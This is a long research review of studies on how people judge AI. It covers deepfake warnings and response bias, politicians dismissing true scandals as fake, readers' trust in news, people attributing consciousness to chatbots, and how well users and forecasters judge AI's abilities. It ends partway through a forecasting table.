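Suppose a warning raises a group's detection of fake clips from 60 to 75 per cent but lowers its accuracy on real clips from 70 to 55 per cent. The group is as good at telling the clips apart as it was before, but its response bias has shifted towards saying "fake". A researcher who tested only fakes would report an improvement, and one who tested only real clips would report a decline.

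Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate discrimination from response bias. The theory assumes that each clip gives the viewer a stronger or weaker impression of being fake, and that the viewer says "fake" when the impression passes some threshold. Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the average impression fake clips make and the average impression real clips make. Response bias, written c, describes where the threshold lies.

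d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

H is the share of fakes that people call fake, F is the share of real clips that they call fake, and z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. In the example, d′ barely changes, from 0.78 before the warning to 0.80 after it. But c falls from 0.14 to −0.27, and a negative value means people lean towards saying "fake".

Whether the extra suspicion does harm depends on how common fakes are. The warning leads the group to catch 15 more of every 100 fakes but also to reject 15 more of every 100 real clips, so it improves accuracy only when fakes outnumber real clips. If only 100 of 2,000 clips are fake, the group rejects 855 real clips after the warning instead of 570, and its accuracy falls from 69.5 to 56 per cent. The extra suspicion could still be worthwhile if missing a fake does far more damage than rejecting a real clip, as it might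 for a bank clerk who hears a customer's voice asking for a large transfer.

### What a warning does

Tests of warnings therefore need real clips as well as fake ones. *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) used both. In the real video, an actor played a politician who wants to make doctors try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. The researchers made a deepfake version by training a face-swapping program on other footage of the actor. They randomly assigned 1,396 people to watch one of the two videos, with or without a warning above it that computers can now make people "appear to say things they've never said".

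Participants then rated how strongly they agreed that the video was a deepfake, on a scale from −3 to 3. Those who had not read the warning could not tell the deepfake from the real video. The warning raised the average rating by 0.5 points for the deepfake and by 0.73 points for the real video. The difference between these increases could be due to chance, but a warning that helped people tell the two videos apart would have raised the deepfake's rating more than the real video's.

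In a second experiment, 1,925 people who knew that Mitt Romney was a Republican watched a real 2002 clip of him promising to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion, an unusual position in his party. Half of them saw the warning.

| | Thought it was a deepfake | Neither agreed nor disagreed | Thought it was not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake of the invented politician, no warning | 24.2% | 32.1% | 43.7% |
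| Deepfake of the invented politician, warning | 35.4% | 38.9% | 25.7% |
| Real clip of Romney, no warning | 24.2% | 45.9% | 29.9% |
| Real clip of Romney, warning | 34.6% | 40.6% | 24.8% |

The warning raised the share of people who thought they had seen a deepfake by almost the same amount for Romney's real promise as for the fake speech, though the two experiments used different clips. People who had read the warning were also 14.1 percentage points less likely to say that Romney had ever supported women's access to abortion.

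The warning appeared directly above the clip, so viewers might reasonably have taken it as a hint about that clip. A news report about deepfakes read a week earlier would probably have less effect, but Ternovski and colleagues did not measure how quickly the suspicion fades. They also caution that their message was alarming and that other ways of informing people might do less harm.

In the first experiment, the added doubt was reasonable in one respect. The warning moved the average rating of the deepfake from −0.4 to 0.1. Half the clips were fake, so people who could not tell them apart should have been near the middle of the scale. Like User B in the earlier example, the warned participants had a fair overall estimate but could not tell real clips from fake ones. The same level of doubt would be much too high for anyone who watches mostly genuine political clips.

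People who suspect fakes but can't reliably identify them can also do harm outside experiments. In 2021, police in Pennsylvania accused a woman of trying to get high-school cheerleaders thrown off their squad by making a deepfake of them vaping. Forensic experts found no evidence of manipulation in the video, and the arresting officer said he had relied on his "naked eye".

*Echoes of Doubt* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025) came closer to showing people what AI tools can do. Canadian adults were shown videos explaining how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney can produce political disinformation or art. The art version separated the effect of learning what AI can do from the effect of hearing about its dangers. The 897 participants then judged whether online news was true or false. The study measured response bias and discrimination separately, and found that the videos made people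 more likely to call news false but no better at telling true news from false.

Tulin and colleagues draw on a theory that people accept most of what they hear unless something makes them suspicious. According to research they cite, people question the truth of a statement unprompted less than 10 per cent of the time. Warnings about AI may make people suspicious, but so may being asked by a researcher whether an item is true. These experiments could therefore overstate how often a warning makes people doubt the news in daily life.

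A researcher reports in The Conway Daily Sun that written information and interactive games both improved people's ability to spot political deepfakes. Spotting more fakes is a gain in skill only if people don't also reject more genuine clips. Some training has raised accuracy on real images without making people more suspicious. Tulin and colleagues point out that other researchers have counted warnings as successful when belief in true news also fell, but by less than belief in false news.

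### Uncertainty after seeing a deepfake

Seeing a deepfake seems to leave more people unsure than deceived. In *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, Vaccari and Chadwick (2020) used a deepfake in which Barack Obama calls Donald Trump a crude name. The comedian Jordan Peele had made it with BuzzFeed as a public warning. The researchers randomly assigned 2,005 British adults to watch a 4-second cut, a 26-second cut or the full video, which was the only version that revealed that it was fake. They then asked whether Obama had ever called Trump that name.

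| | Yes | Don't know | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-second cut | 14.9% | 35.1% | 50.0% |
| 26-second cut | 16.4% | 36.9% | 46.7% |
| Full video with the reveal | 16.9% | 27.5% | 55.6% |

People who saw a version of the deepfake without the reveal that it was fake were no more likely to believe that Obama had made the insult than people who saw the full video, but they were more often unsure. Everyone in the experiment watched a deepfake, so the results don't show whether watching one created uncertainty or whether the reveal removed uncertainty that people already had. Some of the doubt was also reasonable, since nobody can know everything Obama has said in private.

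The researchers estimated that the added uncertainty very slightly lowered trust in news on social media. Seeing a version of the video without the reveal made people 8.5 percentage points more likely to be unsure, and unsure people rated their trust 0.175 points lower on a four-point scale. Multiplying the two gives a drop of about 0.015 points. This estimate is less certain than the effect on uncertainty, because the researchers could randomly assign the videos but not who became unsure.

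### Calling a true scandal fake

Schiff and colleagues tested whether politicians gain by calling a true story fake. In five experiments between February 2021 and November 2022, 15,287 American adults read or watched a report of a real scandal in which a politician made an insensitive or embarrassing remark. The reports covered two Democrats and two Republicans, none still in office. In four of the experiments, some participants saw no response from the politician, while others read an invented statement in which the politician called the story false or the video a deepfake. One version of the statement played on uncertainty about what is true, and the other tried to rally supporters against the politician's opponents.

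After written reports, the uncertainty version raised support for the politician by an average of 0.17 standard deviations across the experiments, and the rallying version raised it by 0.21. In the first experiment, about 44 per cent of people who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 per cent of those who read one of the denials.

Calling a video a deepfake helped in only one of four tests, with a gain of 0.14 standard deviations for the rallying version in November 2022. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22 per cent in the first experiment with video to 8 per cent in that one, which fits Chesney and Citron's prediction. But the later experiment also took place just after an election, when partisan feeling may have been stronger, and it recruited people from a different survey company. All five experiments are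 older than today's video generators, so people may now find it easier to believe that a real video is fake.

The wording of the statements may explain part of the difference between text and video. A politician can dispute a written report just by saying it is untrue, but calling a video a deepfake alleges that somebody made the effort to fabricate it.

Liars could flatly deny a scandal long before deepfakes, so the comparison most relevant to AI is between a flat denial and a claim of misinformation. In the third experiment, 2,996 people read a written scandal followed by an apology, a flat denial or a claim of misinformation. Support was 0.10 standard deviations higher after the claim of misinformation than after the apology, while the flat denial did not do significantly better than the apology. But the claim of misinformation raised support by only 0.06 more than the flat denial, a difference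 small enough to be due to chance. The evidence that mentioning fakes makes a lie more effective is therefore weak. Schiff and colleagues suggest that flat denials may also have become more believable, which their experiment could not test.

It is not clear that the politicians gained by changing what people believed. In the last experiment, 44 per cent of those who saw no response thought the politician had made the remark, compared with 36 per cent of those who read one denial and 35 per cent of those who read the other. But the earlier experiments asked a vaguer question about belief and found no consistent effect. Some people may have forgiven the politician, or admired the defiance, while still believing the story.

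Some doubt comes from partisanship rather than AI. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* describes experiments with 5,724 Americans in 2020, in which people tended to doubt scandals that reflected badly on their own party, regardless of the evidence. Ternovski and colleagues mention Donald Trump supporters who suggested in January 2021 that his video conceding the election was a deepfake. In the experiments by Schiff and colleagues, however, a denial meant to rally supporters raised support for the politician even among people from the opposing party, by 0.17 standard deviations, compared with 0.28 in the politician's own party.

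The denials did not reduce trust in the media compared with silence, so a liar can benefit from them without lowering people's general opinion of the news. But these experiments tested single statements, and years of denials might have a different effect.

These experiments did not test Chesney and Citron's full prediction. Ternovski and colleagues changed how much people were thinking about deepfakes, but no politician in their experiments called anything fake. Schiff and colleagues had politicians call true stories fake, but did not vary awareness of deepfakes in their main comparisons. A direct test would randomly warn some people about deepfakes, then see whether a false denial wins more support among them than among the rest.

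### The newspaper quiz

If people cannot tell real pictures from fakes, they might give up on news altogether or turn to sources that check their pictures. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2025) studied this with readers of the Süddeutsche Zeitung, a large and respected German newspaper. In February and March 2025, 17,199 people, 94 per cent of them subscribers, took one of two short quizzes, assigned at random. One showed three pairs of pictures and asked, for each pair, whether the left picture, the right picture, both or neither was made by AI. The other used real pictures and asked which countries they came from.

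Readers got 28 per cent of the AI questions right, compared with the 25 per cent expected from random guessing among four answers. Four in five got at most one of the three questions right. In the quiz about countries, readers got 88 per cent right.

The table shows the effects of the AI quiz compared with the other quiz, using updated figures from Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026). The researchers could follow the reading habits and subscriptions of about 6,000 participants.

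| | Effect of the AI quiz |
|---|---|
| Concern about misinformation | 0.31 standard deviations higher |
| Trust in six news outlets and social networks, averaged | 0.05 standard deviations lower |
| Daily visits to the newspaper's site in the first three days | about 2.5% higher |
| Share still subscribing after five months | about 1.1 percentage points higher |

Trust in the newspaper itself fell too, by 0.02 points from an average of 2.91 out of 3. Yet readers who took the AI quiz visited the newspaper more, and about 3 per cent of them had dropped their subscription after five months, compared with about 4 per cent of the others.

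Campante and colleagues explain this with a model in which readers value a source for its accuracy. AI fakes make every source less reliable, but they do less harm to a newspaper that checks its pictures. If, to use invented figures, fakes lowered a newspaper's accuracy from 95 to 93 per cent and a social media feed's from 80 to 60 per cent, a reader who knew this would trust both less but have more reason to read the newspaper. So readers who cannot recognise a fake picture can still use what they know about who published it.

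The evidence fits this model without proving it. The researchers tracked visits only to the Süddeutsche Zeitung, so they could not see whether readers were moving away from less reliable sources. Most participants already paid for the newspaper and trusted it almost completely, and people without such a source might just become more doubtful. The rise in visits was no longer statistically significant after the first five days. A February 2026 survey of a different sample, testing for longer-lasting effects, found none on concern or trust.

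Doubt about pictures can also lower people's opinion of an outlet that used a real photograph. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a news agency photograph or a similar AI image. Many people thought the real photograph was AI-made. People who thought their picture was AI-made rated the outlet's quality about 10 percentage points lower, and their interest in its newsletter was lower by about the same amount, even when the photograph was real. However, these beliefs were not randomly assigned, and people who already thought little of the outlet may have been quicker to suspect its pictures.

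The newspaper researchers have also run a larger trial with about 150,000 subscribers. According to AEA RCT Registry's *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025), one group received an article on how to spot deepfake videos, with a quiz that explained what to look for after each question. This is closer to training than to a warning, but the main outcomes are visits and subscriptions, not whether readers learn to tell real videos from fake ones.

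### Seeing fakes and making them

Experiments with warnings can't show whether using AI makes people more or less doubtful overall, because use could have conflicting effects. A person who makes a convincing picture of an event that never happened learns first-hand how easy it is, which might make them more suspicious than a warning would. They also see many pictures they know are AI-made, which might make them better at telling AI pictures from real ones. But if their pictures look clumsy, they might not be suspicious enough of better fakes.

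Participants in the experiment by Tulin and colleagues watched videos of what AI tools can produce, but had no chance to try the tools or see them fail. A comparable experiment on hands-on use would randomly assign some people to make fake pictures and others to do something unrelated. Both groups would then judge a mixture of real and fake pictures, including some from tools they had not used, and the researchers would count how often people mistook fake pictures for real ones and real pictures for fakes.

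Most of the experiments also used one warning, one clip or one short quiz, while regular users see AI output every day. Ternovski and colleagues suggest that repeated contact with deepfakes might reduce the suspicion that a first warning causes. They cite an experiment by Groh and colleagues in which people did not get better at telling real videos from fakes over ten attempts.

Close work with AI does not always make people suspicious of everything. In a study by Russell and colleagues, five expert readers wrongly flagged only about 6 per cent of the human articles as AI-written. But the researchers had picked most of these readers for their accuracy, so an ordinary user who becomes familiar with AI writing may not become as good at recognising human writing.

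## Does regular use make people more likely to see a mind in AI?

People who talk to a chatbot every day may come to feel that it understands them, likes them or has experiences of its own, but this seems to depend more on the kind of chatbot than on how often they use it. In a four-week randomised trial, people who talked to a warm chatbot were more inclined to think AI is conscious than people who talked to a cold one. Survey results conflict on whether frequent users see more of a mind in AI than other people do.

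### Beliefs that people can check

Measuring calibration means comparing people's beliefs with the right answer, and there is no agreed answer to whether AI is conscious, meaning that it has experiences such as pain or pleasure. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *AI and Consciousness*, argues that neither the experts nor the public know. He notes that Stanislas Dehaene, a leading advocate of one of the main scientific theories of consciousness, argued with two colleagues in 2017 that a few simple changes could make self-driving cars conscious. *Growing reports of conscious AI from chat interactions* mentions a survey in which experts' median estimate was a 50 per cent chance that conscious AI could exist by mid-century. Studies can therefore show whether using AI changes people's beliefs about its consciousness, but not whether it makes them more accurate.

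Other beliefs about an AI's mind can be checked. A companion chatbot may greet a user with "I missed you", but an ordinary chatbot runs only while it is producing a reply, so it could not have missed anyone between conversations. If a user believes that it remembers last week's talk about their mother, its developer knows whether any record of that talk reaches the system. Someone who thinks a chatbot is especially fond of them can find out whether it writes to strangers in the same way. Understanding is harder to check because people mean different things by it, but a user can at least test whether a chatbot that has explained a rule can apply it to a new case.

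Treating a chatbot as if it had a mind can also be useful. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* sets out the argument that people can predict what ChatGPT will write by thinking of it as a helpful, honest assistant with matching beliefs and goals. The same habit misleads people when they assume that tasks they find hard are also hard for AI. But someone who predicts a chatbot's replies well could still be undecided, or wrong, about whether it feels anything.

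### Who thinks ChatGPT is conscious

In July 2023, the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 American adults to rate ChatGPT's capacity for conscious experience from 1 ("clearly does not have conscious experiences") to 100. Two-thirds gave a rating above 1, but the average was only 25.6. More frequent users of such tools gave higher ratings. Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* and the University of Waterloo's *Is AI conscious? Most people say yes* both overstate the result, because a rating of 2 was enough to count towards the majority. People also attribute much less sentience to AI than to living things, according to the paper *AI and Consciousness* (2026), which is separate from Schwitzgebel's book of the same title.

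The link between using AI and seeing a mind in it could run in either direction. Using ChatGPT may make it seem conscious, but people who already think it has a mind may enjoy talking to it more and so use it more. Some people are also more inclined than others to see minds in machines, which could lead them both to use ChatGPT more and to rate it as more conscious. Survey answers may not always reflect beliefs, either. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) suggests that some people call a chatbot conscious in a survey because they think that is the expected answer, since the media so often describe chatbots in psychological terms.

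A second survey weakens the evidence for a link with ordinary use. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) put the same question to 410 American adults in the summer of 2024. They asked separately about use of chatbots such as ChatGPT and of "social AI" such as Replika and Character.AI, which offer users a companion or character to talk to. Use of ordinary chatbots had no clear link with how conscious people thought ChatGPT was, but people who used social AI more often rated ChatGPT as more conscious. Each step up an eight-level scale of social AI use, from "never" to "more than once a day", went with a rating 4.5 points higher, which puts the heaviest users about 31 points above people who had never tried social AI.

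Those ratings were of ChatGPT, not of the companion, so impressions of one system may carry over to another. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) offers more direct evidence of this. It followed people who already had an AI companion as they used a new chatbot for several weeks. In the first week, they rated the two as about equally human-like. By the second week, the ratings differed by 0.67 points, and by the fourth the difference had shrunk to 0.27, small enough to be due to chance.

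In *Digital Companionship* (2025), Replika users rated their chatbot 3.53 for personhood on average, while ChatGPT users rated theirs 2.30. Replika was designed to seem like a companion, but people who choose companion apps may already differ from other users, so the survey can't separate the effect of the product from differences between the people who chose each one.

Very brief contact may slightly raise people's ratings of AI's mental abilities. Colombatto and colleagues cite a study by Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone in which seeing as few as three of ChatGPT's answers led people to attribute more mental abilities to it. In their own study, they randomly assigned people to rate ChatGPT before or after a quiz in which they received 40 pieces of advice labelled as ChatGPT's. Those who took the quiz first rated its consciousness 24.2 on average, compared with 18.7 for the others. The evidence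 for this difference is weak, since one statistical test just reached significance and another did not support it.

### Three weeks with Replika

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Of these, 155 finished. On days 7, 14 and 21, participants rated their chatbot or games on 22 items covering feelings, consciousness, the ability to plan and general human-likeness.

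This trial can't show whether use makes AI seem more human. The first ratings came after a week of use, Guingrich and Graziano did not report a test of whether they rose or fell after that, and the control group rated word games instead of a chatbot. (Some of the players did attribute mental states to the games.)

On day 1, before they knew which task they would get, participants said how much they wanted company, support or someone to talk to. Among those who then used Replika, people who wanted these things more tended to see it as more human-like (a correlation of 0.40). There was almost no such link among those who played word games (0.07). Loneliness did not predict the ratings of Replika (0.03), but people's initial opinions of AI did. Replika can't have caused wishes and opinions that people held before they used it, so what they saw in it probably came partly from them.

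### A warm chatbot and a cold one

The largest trial, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), enrolled 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers identified a pattern of internal activity in Meta's LLM Llama 3.1 that goes with seeking a relationship with the user, then strengthened or weakened it to make five versions of the chatbot. Versions at the warm end joked, displayed emotion, claimed to have had life experiences and showed an interest in the user, while those at the cold end were formal and impersonal. The researchers randomly assigned each person a version and a topic, either personal matters or British politics, and also randomized whether the chatbot had access to summaries of their earlier conversations.

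The table gives the difference between people with warm versions and people with cold ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

| | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| The chatbot is more like a friend than a tool | +14.5 |
| AI assistants seem conscious when I interact with them | +11.0 |
| I felt understood by the chatbot | +10.3 |
| AI assistants really are conscious, self-aware or able to feel | +4.9 |

The second and fourth questions were about AI assistants in general, so four weeks with one chatbot had affected how people saw other AI assistants too. The effect on how conscious AI seemed was more than twice the effect on how conscious people believed it to be, and most participants still did not think AI was truly conscious. Discussing personal matters also made AI seem more conscious, by 5.4 points, and giving the chatbot access to earlier conversations did so by 4.5 points.

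The trial is good evidence that a chatbot's manner affects whether people see a mind in it, but much weaker evidence about the effect of use, because everyone in it used a chatbot. The researchers asked about consciousness only at the end, so the gap could have opened because warm chatbots raised people's ratings, cold ones lowered them, or both. The warm versions were also more likely to flatter, which may have contributed.

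Kirk and colleagues have some evidence that repetition matters. In a separate study, 1,506 people had a single session with one of the five versions. A month later, those who had used a warm version believed in AI consciousness only 0.9 points more than those who had used a cold one, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers conclude that people need repeated conversations before they generalise from one chatbot to AI as a whole. But they did not randomly assign people to one study or the other. One group also answered just after the last of about twenty conversations, while the other answered weeks after its only one, so a single conversation might have had an effect that faded.

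Developers can change the features that make a chatbot seem conscious without increasing its knowledge. *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes a survey in which an LLM's emotional expression and reflection on its own thinking made it seem conscious more than its apparent knowledge did, though the same cue sometimes had opposite effects on different people. Phrases such as "I might be wrong" are among these cues, according to *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, similar phrases helped people judge how far to believe an LLM, so wording that improves calibration about its answers may also encourage people to see a mind behind them.

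### What the chatbot remembered

Kirk and colleagues also asked participants whether the chatbot seemed to remember previous conversations, a question with a right answer. The chatbot had access to summaries of those conversations for half the participants and started afresh each time for the other half. On a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("definitely"), the first group's average was 83.6 and the second's was 33.0, so people could clearly tell the two kinds of chatbot apart.

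People whose chatbot had no memory still rated its personalisation at 33, well above zero. Within this group, those with a warm version rated it 13.2 points more personalised than those with a cold one. This resembles response bias, because warmth made people more willing to believe that the chatbot knew them, although the warm version had no more information about them than the cold one. Some users may have mentioned earlier conversations themselves and mistaken a friendly reply for a sign of memory.

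### A year of metaphors

People described AI in more human-like terms after ChatGPT came into wide use. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked about 1,000 Americans a month to complete the sentence "AI is like ...". The 11,790 usable answers, collected in twelve months of surveys between May 2023 and August 2024, included a Swiss Army knife, a fairy godmother and a thief.

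To measure how human-like each metaphor was, the researchers had a language model estimate which pronoun would fit best in place of "AI":

human-likeness = log( (P(he) + P(she)) / P(it) )

The human-likeness score for each metaphor uses the probabilities that a language model gives to words. "He is a teacher" is more likely than "It is a teacher", so "AI is a teacher" scores above zero and counts as human-like. This score rose by 34 per cent over the period, as people increasingly compared AI to a teacher, a friend or an assistant, and less often to a computer or a search engine. The metaphors' implied warmth rose by 41 per cent, while their implied competence fell by 8 per cent.

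Each month's figures come from different people, so they don't show that anyone changed their mind after using AI. The products changed too. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on how relationship-seeking their behavior was, and the average score rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The age differences also fit poorly with the idea that use leads people to see AI as human-like. People aged 38 and over gave more human-like metaphors than younger people, although young adults used AI most in the Yale Youth Poll.

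A human-like metaphor need not imply a mind, either, since someone who calls AI an assistant may mean only that it does an assistant's work. This may help explain why the surveys of consciousness show the opposite trend. The share of participants who gave ChatGPT the lowest possible rating rose from 33 per cent in 2023 to 43 per cent in 2024, and the average rating fell from 25.6 to 21.5. But an earlier pair of American surveys by the Sentience Institute found that people attributed more of a mind to AI in 2023 than in 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

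### Whether familiarity breaks the spell

Heavy use could also make people less likely to see a mind in AI. A sympathetic reply may charm a new user, but someone who has had hundreds of them will have noticed the stock phrases, the forgotten details and the praise for whatever they write. The fall in consciousness ratings between 2023 and 2024 would fit this view, since Americans had another year to get used to ChatGPT. But Colombatto and colleagues think it more likely that the two samples differed, because other research links use with higher ratings.

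Studies that follow the same people over time give the idea some support. In a study by Croes and Antheunis, summarised by Guingrich and Graziano, 118 people had seven short conversations with a chatbot called Mitsuku over three weeks. They found it less socially attractive over that time and did not regard it as a friend at the end. Mitsuku was much cruder than an LLM, and people may have run out of things to say to it. But in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people's feeling that the chatbot understood them also fell, by 1.7 points a week, and it fell faster with warmer versions. A warm chatbot was 11 points more engaging than a cold one in the first conversation but only 4 points more engaging in the twentieth. In a study that compared Replika with word games, 22 per cent of the Replika users went on using it afterwards, while 62 per cent of the word-game players went on playing.

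People can get bored with a chatbot and still see a mind in it. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, whether people saw their chatbot as a friend or a tool did not change significantly after the first week. Their sadness at the end of each week's conversations increased, mainly in the last week, when they were about to lose access. On the final day, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and let them say goodbye, which took time and earned no extra pay. Forty-four per cent did, and people who had talked to a chatbot for a month were about twice as likely to do so as people who had talked to one only once. Some of this may be politeness, which people show to computers even when they don't believe computers care.

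### Mind and reliance

If people rely more on an AI that seems to have a mind, a mistaken impression of one could lead to overreliance. Colombatto and colleagues tested this with a quiz that included questions such as whether Colombia or Germany has the larger population. Participants answered, saw "ChatGPT's choice" and could then change their answer. The choices actually came from earlier participants, which let the researchers control the advice. When the advice contradicted their answer, participants switched 58 per cent of the time.

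People who thought ChatGPT was more conscious did not take its advice more often. The correlation was −0.10, and the data were about fifty times more likely if there was no link than if there was a positive one. People who credited it with more intelligence, such as memory and reasoning, did take its advice more often. Among people who thought it had no feelings at all, rating its intelligence ten points higher went with switching to its answer about 3 percentage points more often. People who credited it with more feelings, such as hope or resentment, took its advice slightly less often. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that an emotional adviser may seem volatile or biased on a question of fact.

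Yet people who saw more consciousness in ChatGPT said they trusted it more in general (a correlation of 0.25). A survey that asked only about trust would therefore have suggested that seeing a mind in AI makes people rely on it, but their decisions did not show this effect.

The advice in the quiz was right 62 per cent of the time, about as often as the participants were on their own, so switching to it left their accuracy unchanged. Participants also did not learn how good the advice was. They followed it as often in the second half as in the first, and those who happened to get better advice did not think ChatGPT more intelligent. They were never told which answers were correct, so their failure to learn fits the finding by Jones and colleagues that people adjust their reliance to a track record only when they get feedback.

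These results are all correlations, and they come from a quiz about populations, where an adviser's feelings are of little use. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave a partner may prefer an adviser that seems to feel something. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people with a warm chatbot reported relying on it slightly more than people with a cold one, by 2.7 points out of 100. Relying on it meant wanting to discuss problems with it between sessions, acting on its advice or using what it had told them. They did not find it more helpful.

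## Do heavy users and specialists judge AI's abilities better than other people?

AI specialists have predicted the technology's progress better than the public has, though both groups have mostly underestimated it. There is no comparable measure of heavy users' accuracy, because surveys record how much they trust AI and worry about it, and these attitudes can't be marked right or wrong.

### Trust and worry

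*Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 people (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that about half of American adults used chatbots in February 2026 and about a quarter used them every day. Forty per cent expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and 16 per cent expected a positive one. Groups that use AI more are also more hopeful about it in some comparisons but not in others.

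| | Use chatbots | Expect a positive effect on society | Expect a negative effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 29 | 66% | 14% | 48% |
| Aged 65 and over | 23% | 15% | 35% |
| Upper income | 66% | 23% | 33% |
| Lower income | 41% | 14% | 40% |

Richer people use chatbots more than poorer people and are more hopeful about AI, but young adults are almost three times as likely to use chatbots as people over 65 and are less hopeful. These groups differ in much besides their use of AI, so the comparisons alone don't show whether use builds confidence. A 22-year-old looking for a first job may fear automation more than a retired teacher does, however often either of them uses ChatGPT.

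Gottfried and colleagues also compared people by how much they had heard about AI, which is not the same as using it. Those who had heard a lot were more likely than those who had heard a little to expect AI to have a positive effect on society (20 against 13 per cent), but about as likely to expect a negative one (39 against 41 per cent). The main difference was that fewer of those who had heard a lot were unsure.

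Comparisons between countries suggest that people who use AI trust it more. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and KPMG. In emerging economies, 80 per cent used AI regularly and 57 per cent trusted it, compared with 58 and 39 per cent in advanced economies. People with some training in AI also reported more trust, but people who already trust AI may be more likely to sign up for training.

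Among programmers, trust in AI tools fell while use rose. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports on a survey of more than 49,000 programmers, in which 84 per cent used AI tools or planned to, up from 76 per cent a year earlier. The Decoder (2025) reports that the share who trusted the accuracy of AI-written code dropped from 43 to 33 per cent over the same year. Nearly half of the programmers used the tools daily, so many of the answers came from people with regular experience of them.

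However, the two surveys did not follow the same people. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) warns that respondents choose to take part and that Stack Overflow changed its question about use in 2025, so part of the rise may come from the new wording.

Trust could have fallen because programmers found faults they had missed at first. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) mentions complaints about code that looks plausible, compiles and still wastes time. But programmers may also have started giving AI harder work, or reluctant colleagues may have started using it because their employers wanted them to. The first explanation would mean that programmers' judgment improved, but the other two would lower trust even if nobody had learned anything about the tools' reliability.

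The survey can't settle this because it didn't measure how often the code was right. Even that measurement wouldn't be enough, because trust also depends on what the code is for. Someone who maintains a payment system may distrust a tool that is right 95 per cent of the time, while someone who writes throwaway scripts may trust one that is right 80 per cent of the time. They could agree on how reliable each tool is and still give different answers about trust. Many experienced users can also make the same mistake, as the programmers in METR's first trial did about their own speed.

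"Trust in AI" also covers several opinions. Gillespie and colleagues found that 54% of the people they surveyed were wary of trusting AI, yet people had more faith in its technical ability than in its safety or its effect on society. Someone can rely on a chatbot for summaries and fear what its owner does with their data without contradiction.

### People who know how AI works

In most of the studies in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025), people who knew less about AI wanted to use it more. Most people assume the opposite. When Tully and colleagues asked four groups, between 64 and 74 per cent of each said that people who know more about AI want to use it more. All 36 executives they asked at a European insurance company said they would aim new AI products at customers who knew more about AI.

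Researchers tested people's knowledge instead of asking them to rate it. One test had 25 multiple-choice questions that the researchers wrote, and the other had 17 that Claude and ChatGPT wrote to cover a published list of AI skills. In one study, 234 American undergraduates took the longer test and then rated how much they would use a chatbot for four assignments, including a poem about falling in love, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (submitting the chatbot's text as written). Students who answered ten more questions correctly gave ratings about half a point lower on average.

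The students with low scores were not necessarily more impressed by what AI can do. In a separate study of 1,000 adults, higher scorers rated AI as more capable and feared it less, yet they were less interested in using it. Tully and colleagues think this is because people who don't know how a program can write a love poem without having been in love find it magical, and so are drawn to it. For tasks that don't seem to need human qualities, however, higher scorers were more interested in using AI.

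The link between knowing less about AI and using it more is weaker for writing assistants such as ChatGPT than for less common tools. *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (Inouzhe Valdes, 2026) reanalysed the study that asked 401 people about their use of AI tools over the previous six months. For four less common kinds of tool (image generators, productivity tools, website designers and health apps), the estimated chance of never having used one rose from 50 per cent among people with knowledge scores far below average to 82 per cent among those far above it. For writing assistants it rose only from 27 to 35 per cent, and whether that difference was statistically significant depended on which other traits the analysis held constant.

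Careless answers could produce some of this pattern. A person who clicks at random will do badly on the quiz and will also claim to have used about four in five of the tools. Random clicking would hardly change the figure for writing assistants, which roughly two-thirds of participants had used, but it would add many false users of the other kinds of tool, each of which only 22 to 35 per cent had used. An attention check at the start and a general knowledge test, which careless people would also fail, reduce this risk but do not remove it.

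None of these studies scored anyone's opinion of AI against its performance. People who scored higher on the tests of AI knowledge thought AI more capable, but Tully and colleagues did not check whether they were right. The studies do show that heavy users of AI are not always the people who know most about it. It also matters that knowledge was tested rather than self-rated, because in the experiments with law-school problems, people who rated their own understanding of AI highly were, if anything, worse at judging their scores.

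### Forecasts that have come due

Researchers can score predictions about AI once the outcomes are known. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, brought together 169 experts and "superforecasters". Superforecasters are people with excellent records at predicting world events, whatever their profession. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions whose answers are now known. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome of four questions about AI. Three concern standard tests of AI models on competition mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and questions about long texts (QuALITY).

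| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
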